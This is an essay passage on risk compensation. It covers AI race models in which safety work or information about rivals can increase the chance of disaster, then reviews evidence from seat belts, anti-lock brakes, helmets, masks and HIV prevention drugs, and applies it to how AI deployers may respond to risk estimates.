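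In one of their examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low, so neither side minds much if it loses. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and the states use only the weaker version if they draw level. A safety improvement that takes the risk from just above either threshold to just below it therefore raises the chance that the race ends in disaster.

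Below 17%, further improvements do help, because the states are already using the most powerful version whenever they can. The same happens when Trammell's lab reaches its limit. Lower enmity makes safety work more likely to backfire, since friendlier rivals hold back more to begin with. With higher enmity, a capable state that has fallen behind may cut corners to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) examines this kind of behaviour with human players.

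The most doubtful assumption is that the states settle on the safest equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues report that for a middle range of incentives, each state holds back from racing only if it expects the other to do the same. Rivals without that trust may already be racing, in which case safety work would reduce restraint less.

In a newer model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*) find the opposite, that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. They study two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. A moving threshold marks how much capability is safe. There is no danger while the leading firm stays below it, but beyond it both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

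Suppose a firm's progress raises its profits twice as fast as equal progress by its rival lowers them, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is constant beyond the threshold. If the threshold moves at half the firms' top speed, the model's formulas rule out lasting restraint when the hazard is below 0.5. If it moves at nine tenths of top speed, they rule out perpetual racing when the hazard is above 0.2. At a hazard of 0.3, lasting restraint is therefore impossible with the slower threshold, and perpetual racing is impossible with the faster one. Firms that keep to a fast-moving threshold give up little, because they grow almost as quickly as firms that race.

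The models give different results because they represent different kinds of safety work. In Trammell's model, the riskless level of capability stays at C = 0 however much safety work people do, and safety work benefits labs that go beyond that level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety work raises the riskless level. Trammell's advice, which fits both results, is to make modest systems safer without making the most powerful ones much safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest the same for some weapons.

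Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do, and that both firms always know where the threshold is. The second assumption is a strong one for AI, because finding the threshold would require accurate risk estimates, which labs still lack.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares safety work with a limit on speed. In his main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get through the period in which AI takes over AI research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, instead of 5%, lowers that chance to 54%. A shared limit on the computing power labs may put into making models more capable lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and set the strength of competition so that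 the labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. The results therefore depend on that scenario and are not forecasts.

### Knowing how strong a rival is

Information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

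With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either team's capability. It is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

A team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would make it slightly more likely to win, but would also make the victories it would have had anyway more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak expects few victories, so it has less to lose by making them unsafe. When both teams' capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

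Making capabilities public can also lower the risk. If enmity and μ are both 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 78% risk when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams also know each other's.

Their least realistic assumption is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces it with a contest between two states in which the better performer is only more likely to win. The *decisiveness* of the race determines how much more likely. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is high and small leads matter a great deal. At low decisiveness, luck matters more, a close rival is less of a reason to cut safety, and public knowledge is safer. In the paper's main example, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two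 once decisiveness passes 6. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than having private knowledge.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed the race. But when the Soviet Union openly showed its progress by launching the Sputnik satellite, the United States hurried to catch up. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so they do not test it. The theory is also hard to apply because it assumes that both sides know how decisive the race is, which the researchers acknowledge is difficult to measure.

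In both of these models, the competitors learn about capability. They already know how likely they are to cause a disaster because they choose their own safety levels, so neither model shows that better *risk* estimates make a race more dangerous. In practice, one test can supply information about both risk and capability. When OpenAI published Astra's results on ExploitBench, outsiders learned something about the danger and rivals learned how far behind they were.

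The competitors in these models also choose only once. If they can watch each other and respond, knowledge of a rival can support restraint. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point, provided the danger grows large enough compared with the profits from continuing. If they learn of it too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster.

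However, when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can lead each to wait for the other to stop, and only much faster news makes stopping worthwhile again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is in a middle range, firms can sustain restraint only if they don't keep new models hidden for too long, since a long delay lets a firm build a large lead before its rival reacts.

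Gan considers labs that publish their research as well as their capability levels. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness can increase risk because teams learn who is ahead but cannot copy the leader. Gan notes that real labs publish late, keep some of their work private, and would also be sharing their research with foreign rivals.

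## Road safety: how much of the gain drivers use up

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Engineering studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without such devices. In *The effects of automobile safety regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded by taking more risk, and that the rules had not reduced deaths. Most later research on whether protected people take more risk starts from his study.

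### Peltzman's estimate and the re-analyses

Peltzman modelled how economic conditions and other factors had affected road deaths before the rules, then compared the model's projections with what happened afterwards. Total deaths were about as high as projected. Fewer car occupants had died than expected, but more pedestrians had, and non-fatal accidents had increased. Peltzman called the offsets "virtually complete". This pattern would be expected if drivers took less care because they thought they would survive a crash, since careless driving endangers pedestrians and seat belts don't protect them.

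The result depends heavily on the projection. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, the devices cut deaths by a sixth, and a projection a sixth too low would hide the entire benefit. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) found numerous errors and showed that the model failed to predict death rates even before the rules took effect. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated the model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offset, but much less than the engineering benefit. Peltzman's monograph, *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), is more modest than his article and describes the evidence as consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

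### Wilde's target level of risk

In 1982 the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed risk homeostasis, the theory that drivers adjust their behavior to keep their risk per hour on the road at a target level. If he is right, only a change in that target can make driving safer for long.

Wilde pointed to Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Road deaths fell, then returned to their old trend within about two years. He suggested that drivers had sensed more danger, taken more care, and relaxed as they got used to the change. Wilde also favours rewards for safe driving, such as a German scheme that paid professional drivers 350 marks for each half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. The two cases show that drivers respond to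 perceived danger and to money, but not that they have a fixed target level of risk, because drivers who simply weigh advantages and disadvantages would respond in the same way.

The General Motors researcher Leonard Evans sets out the main objections to homeostasis in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991). He writes the actual change in safety as (1 + f) times the change expected if nobody altered their behaviour. An f of 0 means that drivers do not respond, and an f of −0.75 means that they offset three quarters of the gain. Homeostasis requires f to be −1 every time, meaning that drivers offset the whole gain, but in 24 comparisons Evans found results ranging from drivers offsetting more than the whole gain to safety improving more than expected.

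Accident records are also hard to reconcile with the theory that drivers keep their risk at a fixed level. Evans reports that US deaths per mile were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988, and that some rural roads had nine times the death rate of urban interstates. Converting these figures to risk per hour does not remove the difference. If drivers on the interstate go twice as fast, the rural road is still 4.5 times as dangerous per hour. A defender of the theory could say that drivers keep the risk they feel constant, rather than the true risk, but nobody could test that claim without a way to measure the feeling.

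### Anti-lock brakes in Munich and Oslo

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep a car's wheels turning when the driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner. In early tests, drivers drove at a set speed and then braked, according to *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation* in Issues in Science and Technology. Such tests measure what the brakes can do, but drivers on a real road choose their own speed. Using records of crashes involving cars without ABS, a German researcher predicted that fitting it to every car would prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes.

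*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes an experiment in Munich that tested whether anti-lock brakes (ABS) reduced crashes. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The drivers with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what the brakes could do in some conditions. Evans adds that drivers seemed to lose more caution on snow and ice than the brakes justified. Drivers therefore offset about 100% of the expected reduction in crashes, but less of the expected reduction in harm, because the extra crashes were milder than the ones ABS prevented.

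Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. German insurers recorded more crashes among cars with ABS, possibly because riskier drivers had chosen it. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers in the United States were more likely to get ABS and airbags. The researchers found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded safety for faster trips.

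A crash count cannot show that drivers became careless, even with random assignment. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans compared seven General Motors models from the year before ABS became standard with the same models a year later. On wet roads, ABS cut the risk of running into the car ahead by an estimated 32% but raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30%. A car that stops sooner leaves less room for the driver behind, so some of the added risk may occur even if drivers with ABS behave as before.

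Researchers in Norway measured driving behaviour more directly by filming 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and questioning the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely than taxis without it. They did not drive faster, perhaps because the traffic was dense. The researchers concluded that drivers compensate more for equipment that prevents crashes, such as ABS, than for equipment that reduces injuries, such as airbags. The researchers did not assign ABS at random, so other differences between the drivers may explain part of the result.

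A controlled test of acceleration gives a more precise figure. Evans and a colleague set waiting cars to accelerate either quickly or slowly, and asked drivers at a junction to judge the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car. The quicker setting gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they used up 74% of it by accepting gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter.

### Did drivers speed up or misuse the brakes?

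In 1994 Kahane, of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), found in early US crash records that cars with antilock brakes (ABS) had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Drivers with ABS may have gone faster, or they may not have known how to use it.

Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) tested the first explanation in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* by recording the speeds and licence plates of 7,464 vehicles on four Ohio highways. Vehicles with ABS averaged 69.89 miles per hour, and those without it averaged 69.50. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that also included site, road surface and vehicle age. Even if it were real, it would lengthen braking distances by only about 1%. However, the researchers worked in daylight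 and mostly on straight roads, and they measured only speed, so they would have missed drivers who followed other vehicles more closely, as in Oslo.

A second NHTSA study, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2002), covered more kinds of behaviour. The researchers lent people instrumented cars for two months, one with ABS and one without. On the analysed stretches of fast road, the 12 drivers with usable data averaged 66.46 miles per hour with ABS and 66.49 without. They made 17.2 lane changes per trip to work with ABS and 18.3 without. They also left slightly more room in front with ABS, the opposite of the Oslo result, but sensor failures limited that measurement to half the drivers. None of these differences was statistically significant. The study could detect a speed difference of about 3.5 miles per hour between younger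 and older drivers, but 12 people are too few to rule out a small effect of ABS.

These drivers also had little chance to learn what ABS could do, because it activated only 17 times in the whole study, mostly on bumps and rough surfaces. In an earlier Canadian experiment on a closed course, drivers who had practised hard braking with ABS for half an hour went faster than drivers with ordinary brakes. Drivers who had only heard the benefits of ABS explained did not go significantly faster.

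Some evidence suggests that drivers misused the brakes. In a national NHTSA survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS. Many misinterpreted the feedback from the brake pedal, and some might have taken their foot off it. In Britain, the transport research laboratory TRL found that women who drove cars with ABS reported more accidents than women who drove cars without it. Women who knew most about ABS reported about as many accidents as those without it, which suggests that ignorance contributed. But even these women did not report clearly fewer accidents than women without ABS, and older men with ABS also reported more accidents.

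Another theory was that drivers in an emergency steered too sharply and, because ABS kept their front wheels gripping, drove off the road. NHTSA staged emergencies on a test track and found that drivers sometimes steered too much, but few left the road as a result. By 2000, a newer analysis of crash records had found that ABS seemed to reduce run-off-road crashes. Neither faster driving nor misuse has been shown to explain the earlier increase.

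### Seat-belt laws

A seat belt reduces the harm from a crash but does not help a driver avoid one. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used data from all US states from 1983 to 1997 to test whether belts make drivers careless. Like Peltzman, they looked at deaths among people outside cars, because belts can affect those people only by changing how others drive.

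Some earlier studies found that more people outside cars died where more drivers wore belts. Cohen and Einav point out that dangerous conditions may lead people to buckle up, which would produce the same correlation even if belts changed nobody's driving. They avoided this problem by looking at changes in belt use that followed new laws. They found that higher belt use reduced deaths among car occupants, by 136 a year for each percentage point in one version of the analysis, and had no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

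They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's figure of 5,536. Deaths outside cars did not clearly increase, which is evidence against explaining the shortfall by belted drivers taking more risks. Cautious people are also more likely to obey a seat-belt law, and if they crash less often, persuading them to wear belts saves fewer lives than the government assumed.

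*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%. Most of its analyses found no effect on people outside cars, but several that gave more weight to populous states linked stricter enforcement to more deaths in that group. By contrast, *Risk compensation or risk reduction* (2007) found that belt laws made people outside cars safer too.

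Direct observation also gives little sign of compensation. When Newfoundland enforced a seat-belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%. Observers measured speed, following distance and two kinds of behaviour at junctions there and in Nova Scotia, which had no such law at the time. The changes were similar in both provinces, except that Newfoundland's drivers slowed down on expressways. Evans puts f for compulsory belts between −0.1 and 0.2, which means that drivers offset at most a tenth of the benefit and may become more careful because fastening a belt reminds them that they could crash.

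### Racing drivers

Stock-car racing avoids some of the problems of ordinary accident data. In NASCAR, the main American series, the cars are similar, the drivers are all highly skilled, and the organisers require the safety equipment (Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) studied races from 1972 to 1993 and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer. According to Jayski's *Study* (2007), accidents increased but total injuries still fell, so the drivers offset only part of the safety gain.

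Andrew Maness later analysed 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in driver safety increased recklessness by up to 3.8%, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014). If crashes rise by 3.8% while each becomes 10% less likely to injure the driver, injuries fall by 6.6% instead of 10%, so drivers offset about a third of the gain.

Drivers' added risk-taking can also endanger other people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimated that Formula One safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which implies that drivers' behavior offset the entire safety gain.

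Compensation is easier to detect in racing, but it is also more likely, because a racing driver gains a great deal by going slightly faster, while a commuter may save a minute. The size of the effect on a racetrack is therefore a poor guide to its size on ordinary roads.

### Warning systems in Israel

Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, 2023) matched Israeli police records for 2018 with data on 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models. They studied systems that sound an alarm and show a warning when the car drifts out of its lane, gets too close to the vehicle ahead or approaches a pedestrian. Models with such a system received about 11% to 14% more speeding tickets, depending on the system, than models of the same category without it, after adjusting for distance driven and the number of cars.

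The researchers used parking tickets to identify drivers who tended to break rules, and found the effect only among those drivers. This suggests that an average can hide a strong response from a minority. But the measure is crude. It counts all the parking tickets for a car model rather than the tickets per car, so a popular model can look prone to violations just because more of them are on the road. Drivers who like to speed may also prefer models with these systems. Because the study counted tickets rather than crashes, it cannot show how much of the safety benefit drivers used up.

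### When drivers compensate

In a lecture on injury prevention, Hedlund says compensation is more likely when people know the measure is there, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behaviour, and are able to change it.

Hedlund's conditions fit much of the road evidence. Drivers do not notice the beams that strengthen car doors, and Evans found no measurable response to any safety change that drivers could not see. They do notice seat belts, but a belt does not change how the car handles and matters only in a crash, which most drivers do not expect to have. Better grip, brakes and acceleration affect every trip. Swedish drivers with studded tyres took a bend faster than drivers without them, though they still kept a larger safety margin. A taxi driver who earns more by finishing trips sooner has a stronger motive to drive faster than a commuter has, and a racing driver's motive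 is stronger still. This fit is only modest support for the conditions, because Hedlund drew them up after many of these studies had appeared.

Someone who receives a risk estimate for an AI system can easily meet all four conditions. A deployer who commissions an estimate will see it. The estimate affects the deployer if it determines whether a release is allowed, or if the deployer would have to pay for an incident. Revenue and competition give the deployer a motive, and a company that decides when and how widely to release its own model has control. An employee who must follow a fixed limit has much less control. Hedlund's conditions therefore suggest that a company in charge of its own releases will respond more like a Munich taxi driver than like a commuter with a new seat belt. They also suggest that it will hold back if an estimate is worse than it expected.

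Israel's traffic lights offer a rough parallel. The green light blinked for its last two or three seconds to warn drivers that it was about to change. Hakkert and Mahalel found in 1978 that the blinking light increased crashes. Evans suggests that some drivers used the warning to try to get through before the red light, then changed their minds and braked, and the cars behind ran into them. A later study using film found that the blinking light put drivers under more pressure to decide and gave them more opportunities for error. The warning may have caused crashes by confusing drivers, even if none wanted to take more risk.

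### How large the offset usually is

| Safety change | Share of the gain that people offset |
| --- | --- |
| Compulsory seat belts (Evans) | 10% at most |
| NASCAR safety equipment, 1994–2013 (Maness) | About a third |
| Faster acceleration at a junction (Evans) | 74% |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | About 100% of the expected fall in crashes, less of the fall in harm |
| Formula One safety changes, 1963–1973 | About 100% |

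The high figures come from professional drivers, or from changes that drivers could feel directly. Drivers probably use up well under half of the gain from most safety measures on ordinary roads, and often almost none of the gain from measures that only reduce injuries. People given more protection sometimes take more risk, but they usually remain safer than before.

Clear cases of an offset above 100% are rare. The best example in Evans's review is an American study of pedestrian crossings. Over five years, drivers hit 177 people in 400 painted crossings and 31 in 400 unpainted ones. Even after allowing for the greater number of people using the painted crossings, the risk to each pedestrian was about twice as high there. Pedestrians were more confident in the painted crossings, but drivers did not become careful enough to make up for it.

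## Protective equipment: helmets, masks and preventive drugs

In most road studies, the drivers had real protection and knew they had it, so the studies cannot separate the effect of protection from the effect of believing in it. The difference matters for AI deployers because a risk estimate changes what they believe without protecting anyone. Helmets, masks and drugs allow a better test, since researchers can give them to some people and not others, ask how safe each person feels, and disguise their purpose.

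### A bicycle helmet at a computer

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested whether a helmet makes people bolder when it cannot protect them. They falsely told 80 adults that a device on their head would track their eye movements. The device was mounted on a bicycle helmet for 39 of them and on a baseball cap for the other 41.

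The participants then pumped up balloons on a screen. Each pump earned more pretend money, but the balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, and a burst wiped out the earnings for that round. On the balloons that did not burst, people in helmets averaged 40.4 pumps and people in caps 31.1, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations. Stopping at 64 pumps earns the most on average, so the extra risk was probably worth taking. The helmet group also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and new experiences, but the groups did not differ in anxiety.

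Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet reminded people of safety without their noticing. If so, Hedlund was wrong to think that people must know about a safety measure before they compensate for it.

In *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, Radun and Lajunen doubt the result. The experimenters knew which group was supposed to take more risk and spent time adjusting each participant's equipment, so they may have conveyed what they expected. The original paper does not say where the participants came from. If they were students at the same university, some may have known about Walker's well-publicised helmet research.

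*Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues, 2019) tried to replicate the finding with 40 people and a different game. In each of 240 rounds, participants chose between a gamble that paid 11 cents or nothing and a less risky one, such as 6 cents or 5. Every gamble paid 5.5 cents on average. The helmet group did not take more risk overall or score higher on sensation seeking. They chose the 11-cent gamble about half the time, whatever the alternative was. Against the safest alternative, they chose it 49% of the time, compared with 26% for people without helmets.

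Schmidt and colleagues interpret this as indifference to risk, caused by weaker mental control. They did find a weaker brain signal associated with such control in the helmet group, but the signal did not predict how often a person gambled. The helmet wearers also felt no safer than the others, rating their security at 8.7 out of 10, against 9.0 in the other group. There is no sign in either experiment that the helmets affected behavior by making people feel protected.

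### Helmets on the road

In an earlier study, published in 2007, Walker used hidden sensors on his bicycle to measure how much room 2,355 vehicles left when overtaking him. They passed closer on average when he wore a helmet, as one would expect if drivers took more risk around somebody who looked protected.

Olivier and Walter re-analysed Walker's data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* (2013). After they adjusted for vehicle size, city and Walker's distance from the kerb, vehicles passed 5.8 cm closer when he wore a helmet. They came within a metre of him on 5.2% of passes with the helmet and 4.1% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2018), a reply, argues that this re-analysis answered a subtly different question from Walker's, and finds that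 drivers passed about a fifth of a standard deviation closer when he wore the helmet.

The two analyses are compatible. Only about 110 passes were closer than a metre, too few to rule out a moderate increase in dangerous ones. A more basic problem is that Walker knew when he was wearing the helmet. Radun and Lajunen point out that he could have ridden differently without meaning to, for example by moving his head as if about to turn.

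*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies. Eighteen did not support the idea that helmets lead to riskier behaviour, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it were Walker's overtaking study and the balloon experiment. In ten studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists, but this may be because careful people are more likely to buy a helmet.

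Three of the studies avoided this problem by observing the same cyclists with and without a helmet, and Esmaeilikia and colleagues classify all three as not supporting risk compensation. *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (2011), one of the three, was a Norwegian experiment with 35 volunteers. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while the others rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues do not count the slower riding as risk compensation because they use the term only for people who take more risk after putting on a helmet. Under a broader definition, in which people adjust to how protected they feel, the regular helmet wearers did compensate. Radun and Olivier, who co-wrote the review, had also co-written the critiques of Walker's work, so a reader may want to check such classifications.

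Even if wearing a helmet leads cyclists to take more risks, the effect would have to be very large to cancel the benefit. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* (Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty, 2023) reports analyses in which helmets cut the odds of a serious head injury in a crash by 60% to 69%. To offset a 60% reduction, serious crashes would have to become about two and a half times as common.

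### Why studies of masks disagree

In April 2020 the World Health Organization warned that masks might create "a false sense of security" and lead people to neglect other precautions against COVID-19. Four groups of researchers used very different methods to look for this effect.

*Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from American phones for the two weeks before and after mask orders. *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021) measured how far the next customer stood from experimenters who queued outside shops with or without a mask. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior* (Liebst, Ejbye-Ernst and colleagues, 2022) used security-camera footage of about 800 pedestrians,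 some in streets where the city had made masks compulsory. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023), masked and unmasked testers asked more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions.

| Study | Place and time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yan and colleagues | United States, 2020 | 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home after a mask order |
| Seres and colleagues | Berlin, April 2020 | Customers stood 9 cm further from a masked person |
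| Liebst and colleagues | Amsterdam and Rotterdam, May to August 2020 | No effect on whether people kept 1.5 m from strangers |
| Aranguren and colleagues | Paris, July and September 2021 | Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 cm closer to a masked person |

The studies conflict partly because they measured different decisions. The phone data show whether people went out, which a mask order could affect even if nobody stood any closer to a stranger. People may feel safer visiting a restaurant, for example, because the other customers will be masked. Yan and colleagues found more restaurant visits after mask orders. They adjusted for case numbers, weather, business reopenings and people's growing weariness with staying at home, but other changes around the same dates could still have contributed. When they compared neighbouring states with and without orders, some pairs showed the opposite effect.

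The Dutch pedestrians had less freedom to compensate by changing their distance from others. In the first Amsterdam footage, more than half came within 1.5 m of a stranger during an average of 25 seconds on camera, and they did so more often when the street was crowded. The order raised mask-wearing only from 3% to 39%, which would dilute any effect in the comparison between streets. The direct comparison between masked and unmasked people avoids that dilution, and it gave strong evidence against a link between mask-wearing and distance.

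The Berlin and Paris results are harder to reconcile, because both experiments measured distance from a masked stranger. The timing may explain the difference. In April 2020 Berlin's shops did not yet require masks, and only about 17% of the customers in the study wore one. Seres and colleagues suggest that a masked person might have seemed ill, seemed to want to be left alone, or reminded others of the danger. By the time of the Paris experiment, in the summer of 2021, masks were familiar and probably sent a weaker signal, so the protection they offered may have mattered more.

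*Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) found the same disagreement across 47 papers. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from somebody in a mask, but in 5 of 6 field experiments they kept the same distance or more. Laboratory participants faced an imaginary disease and could often guess the purpose of the study, whereas most people in the field experiments did not know they were being studied. Of ten studies of how mask policies affected movement, five found people went out more, four found no change and one found they went out less. Millest and colleagues conclude that the evidence is not consistently for or against risk compensation.

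One laboratory experiment in their review also recorded how far apart people normally stood. Participants stood about their normal distance from masked figures and further away from unmasked ones. Without that baseline, the results would have suggested that masks bring people closer, when participants were mainly avoiding bare faces.

### Drugs that prevent HIV

People without HIV can take drugs called pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to avoid infection. Critics feared that users would give up condoms. One review summarised in *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) concluded that PrEP protected every group at risk, and found no evidence that users had more partners or used condoms less. The same was true in follow-up studies in which participants knew they were taking the real drug, but they had received counselling that ordinary users might not get.

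Another review of follow-up and demonstration projects found some evidence that participants used condoms less and had more partners without them, though perhaps only among men who already had sex without condoms. In interviews, about half of 41 participants in the PROUD trial said they took more risks. Users interviewed in a second trial, iPrEx, said they felt safe where they had once worried, but those who had intended to stop using condoms had not done so.

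Behaviour has not changed enough to cancel PrEP's effect on HIV. Rojas Castro and colleagues report that new HIV infections fell as more people took PrEP. Other sexually transmitted infections are a greater concern, because PrEP does not prevent them and sex without condoms spreads them. Many studies have reported more of these infections among users. But rates were already rising before PrEP arrived, and users get tested more often, which finds infections that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

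Rojas Castro and colleagues want researchers to stop focusing on risk compensation in this field. They argue that studies often apply the term to any fall in condom use, without checking whether people's sense of risk had changed or whether the drug had become less effective. They also think the worry stems from moral disapproval of sex, and note that people raised it earlier about the contraceptive pill, syphilis treatment and needle exchanges. They count a less fearful sex life among the drug's benefits.

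These are good reasons not to withhold an effective drug just because some users become less careful. They are weaker reasons for abandoning the concept of risk compensation, since a drug can greatly reduce HIV infections even if users give up some of the protection. Economists would not be surprised that users value what they get in exchange.

### Is it the protection or the belief?

An ordinary drug trial cannot show whether people take more risks because they believe they are protected. If nobody knows who is taking the real drug, both groups have the same reason to take more risks. Rojas Castro and colleagues note that a proper test would compare people who believe a treatment protects them with people who believe it does not, which would be unethical for HIV. However, researchers can change beliefs about HIV risk without giving anyone a drug.

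Aranguren and colleagues tested the link between perceived risk and behaviour more directly in a virtual-reality experiment. They told 64 people that the characters they met might carry an airborne disease, then asked them to approach each character to a suitable distance for talking. Participants came 12% to 18% closer when the character wore a mask. They then estimated their chance of infection at the distances they had chosen, and the mask lowered these estimates by 36% to 51%. Those whose estimates fell most had moved closest. For someone whose estimate did not change, the mask's predicted effect on distance was indistinguishable from zero.

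Nobody could catch a disease from these characters, so the masks gave no protection, and participants responded to what a mask meant to them. But the experimenters varied the masks, not participants' beliefs, and asked about risk only after participants had chosen where to stand. Some participants may have lowered their risk estimates to justify having come close.

The Paris experiment provides less evidence than it seems to. Masks made pedestrians 24 to 29 percentage points more likely to consider the risk low, and Aranguren and colleagues calculate that pedestrians who did so because of the mask came 4 to 15 cm closer. This calculation attributes the mask's whole effect on distance to perceived risk. Dividing the average change of about 2.5 cm by the roughly 26% of people whose view changed gives a little over 9 cm each. If masks also bring people closer by muffling speech, that figure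 is too high. Only a quarter of the pedestrians answered the question about risk, and the researchers estimated the remaining answers statistically.

Still, perceived risk is the best available explanation for the cases where people did compensate. It fits the Norwegian cyclists, whose response depended on whether they were used to wearing a helmet. The balloon experiment is the main exception, because nobody in it had reason to think a helmet would help, but its result did not replicate cleanly.

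If believing in a protection is enough to make people take more risk, the reassuring finding that people offset only part of their protection does not carry over to information. Aranguren and colleagues found that masks remained worthwhile even if they only halved the risk of infection and brought people 15 cm closer, though they had to assume how infection risk changes with distance. In a simpler case, a mask halves the risk and standing closer raises it by 20%, so the wearer's companion faces 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of the original risk. If the mask is useless but the companion trusts it and stands closer, the risk rises to 1.2 times the original.

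An AI deployer that releases a system more widely after a lower risk estimate is in a similar position to the companion with the useless mask, even if the estimate is correct. The wider release may still be worthwhile. Yan and colleagues note that mask orders could likewise help an economy recover if people had been overestimating the danger of going out.

People also seem to become more cautious when they believe they are less protected. The cyclists who were used to helmets rode more slowly without them, and the laboratory participants kept more distance from unmasked faces.

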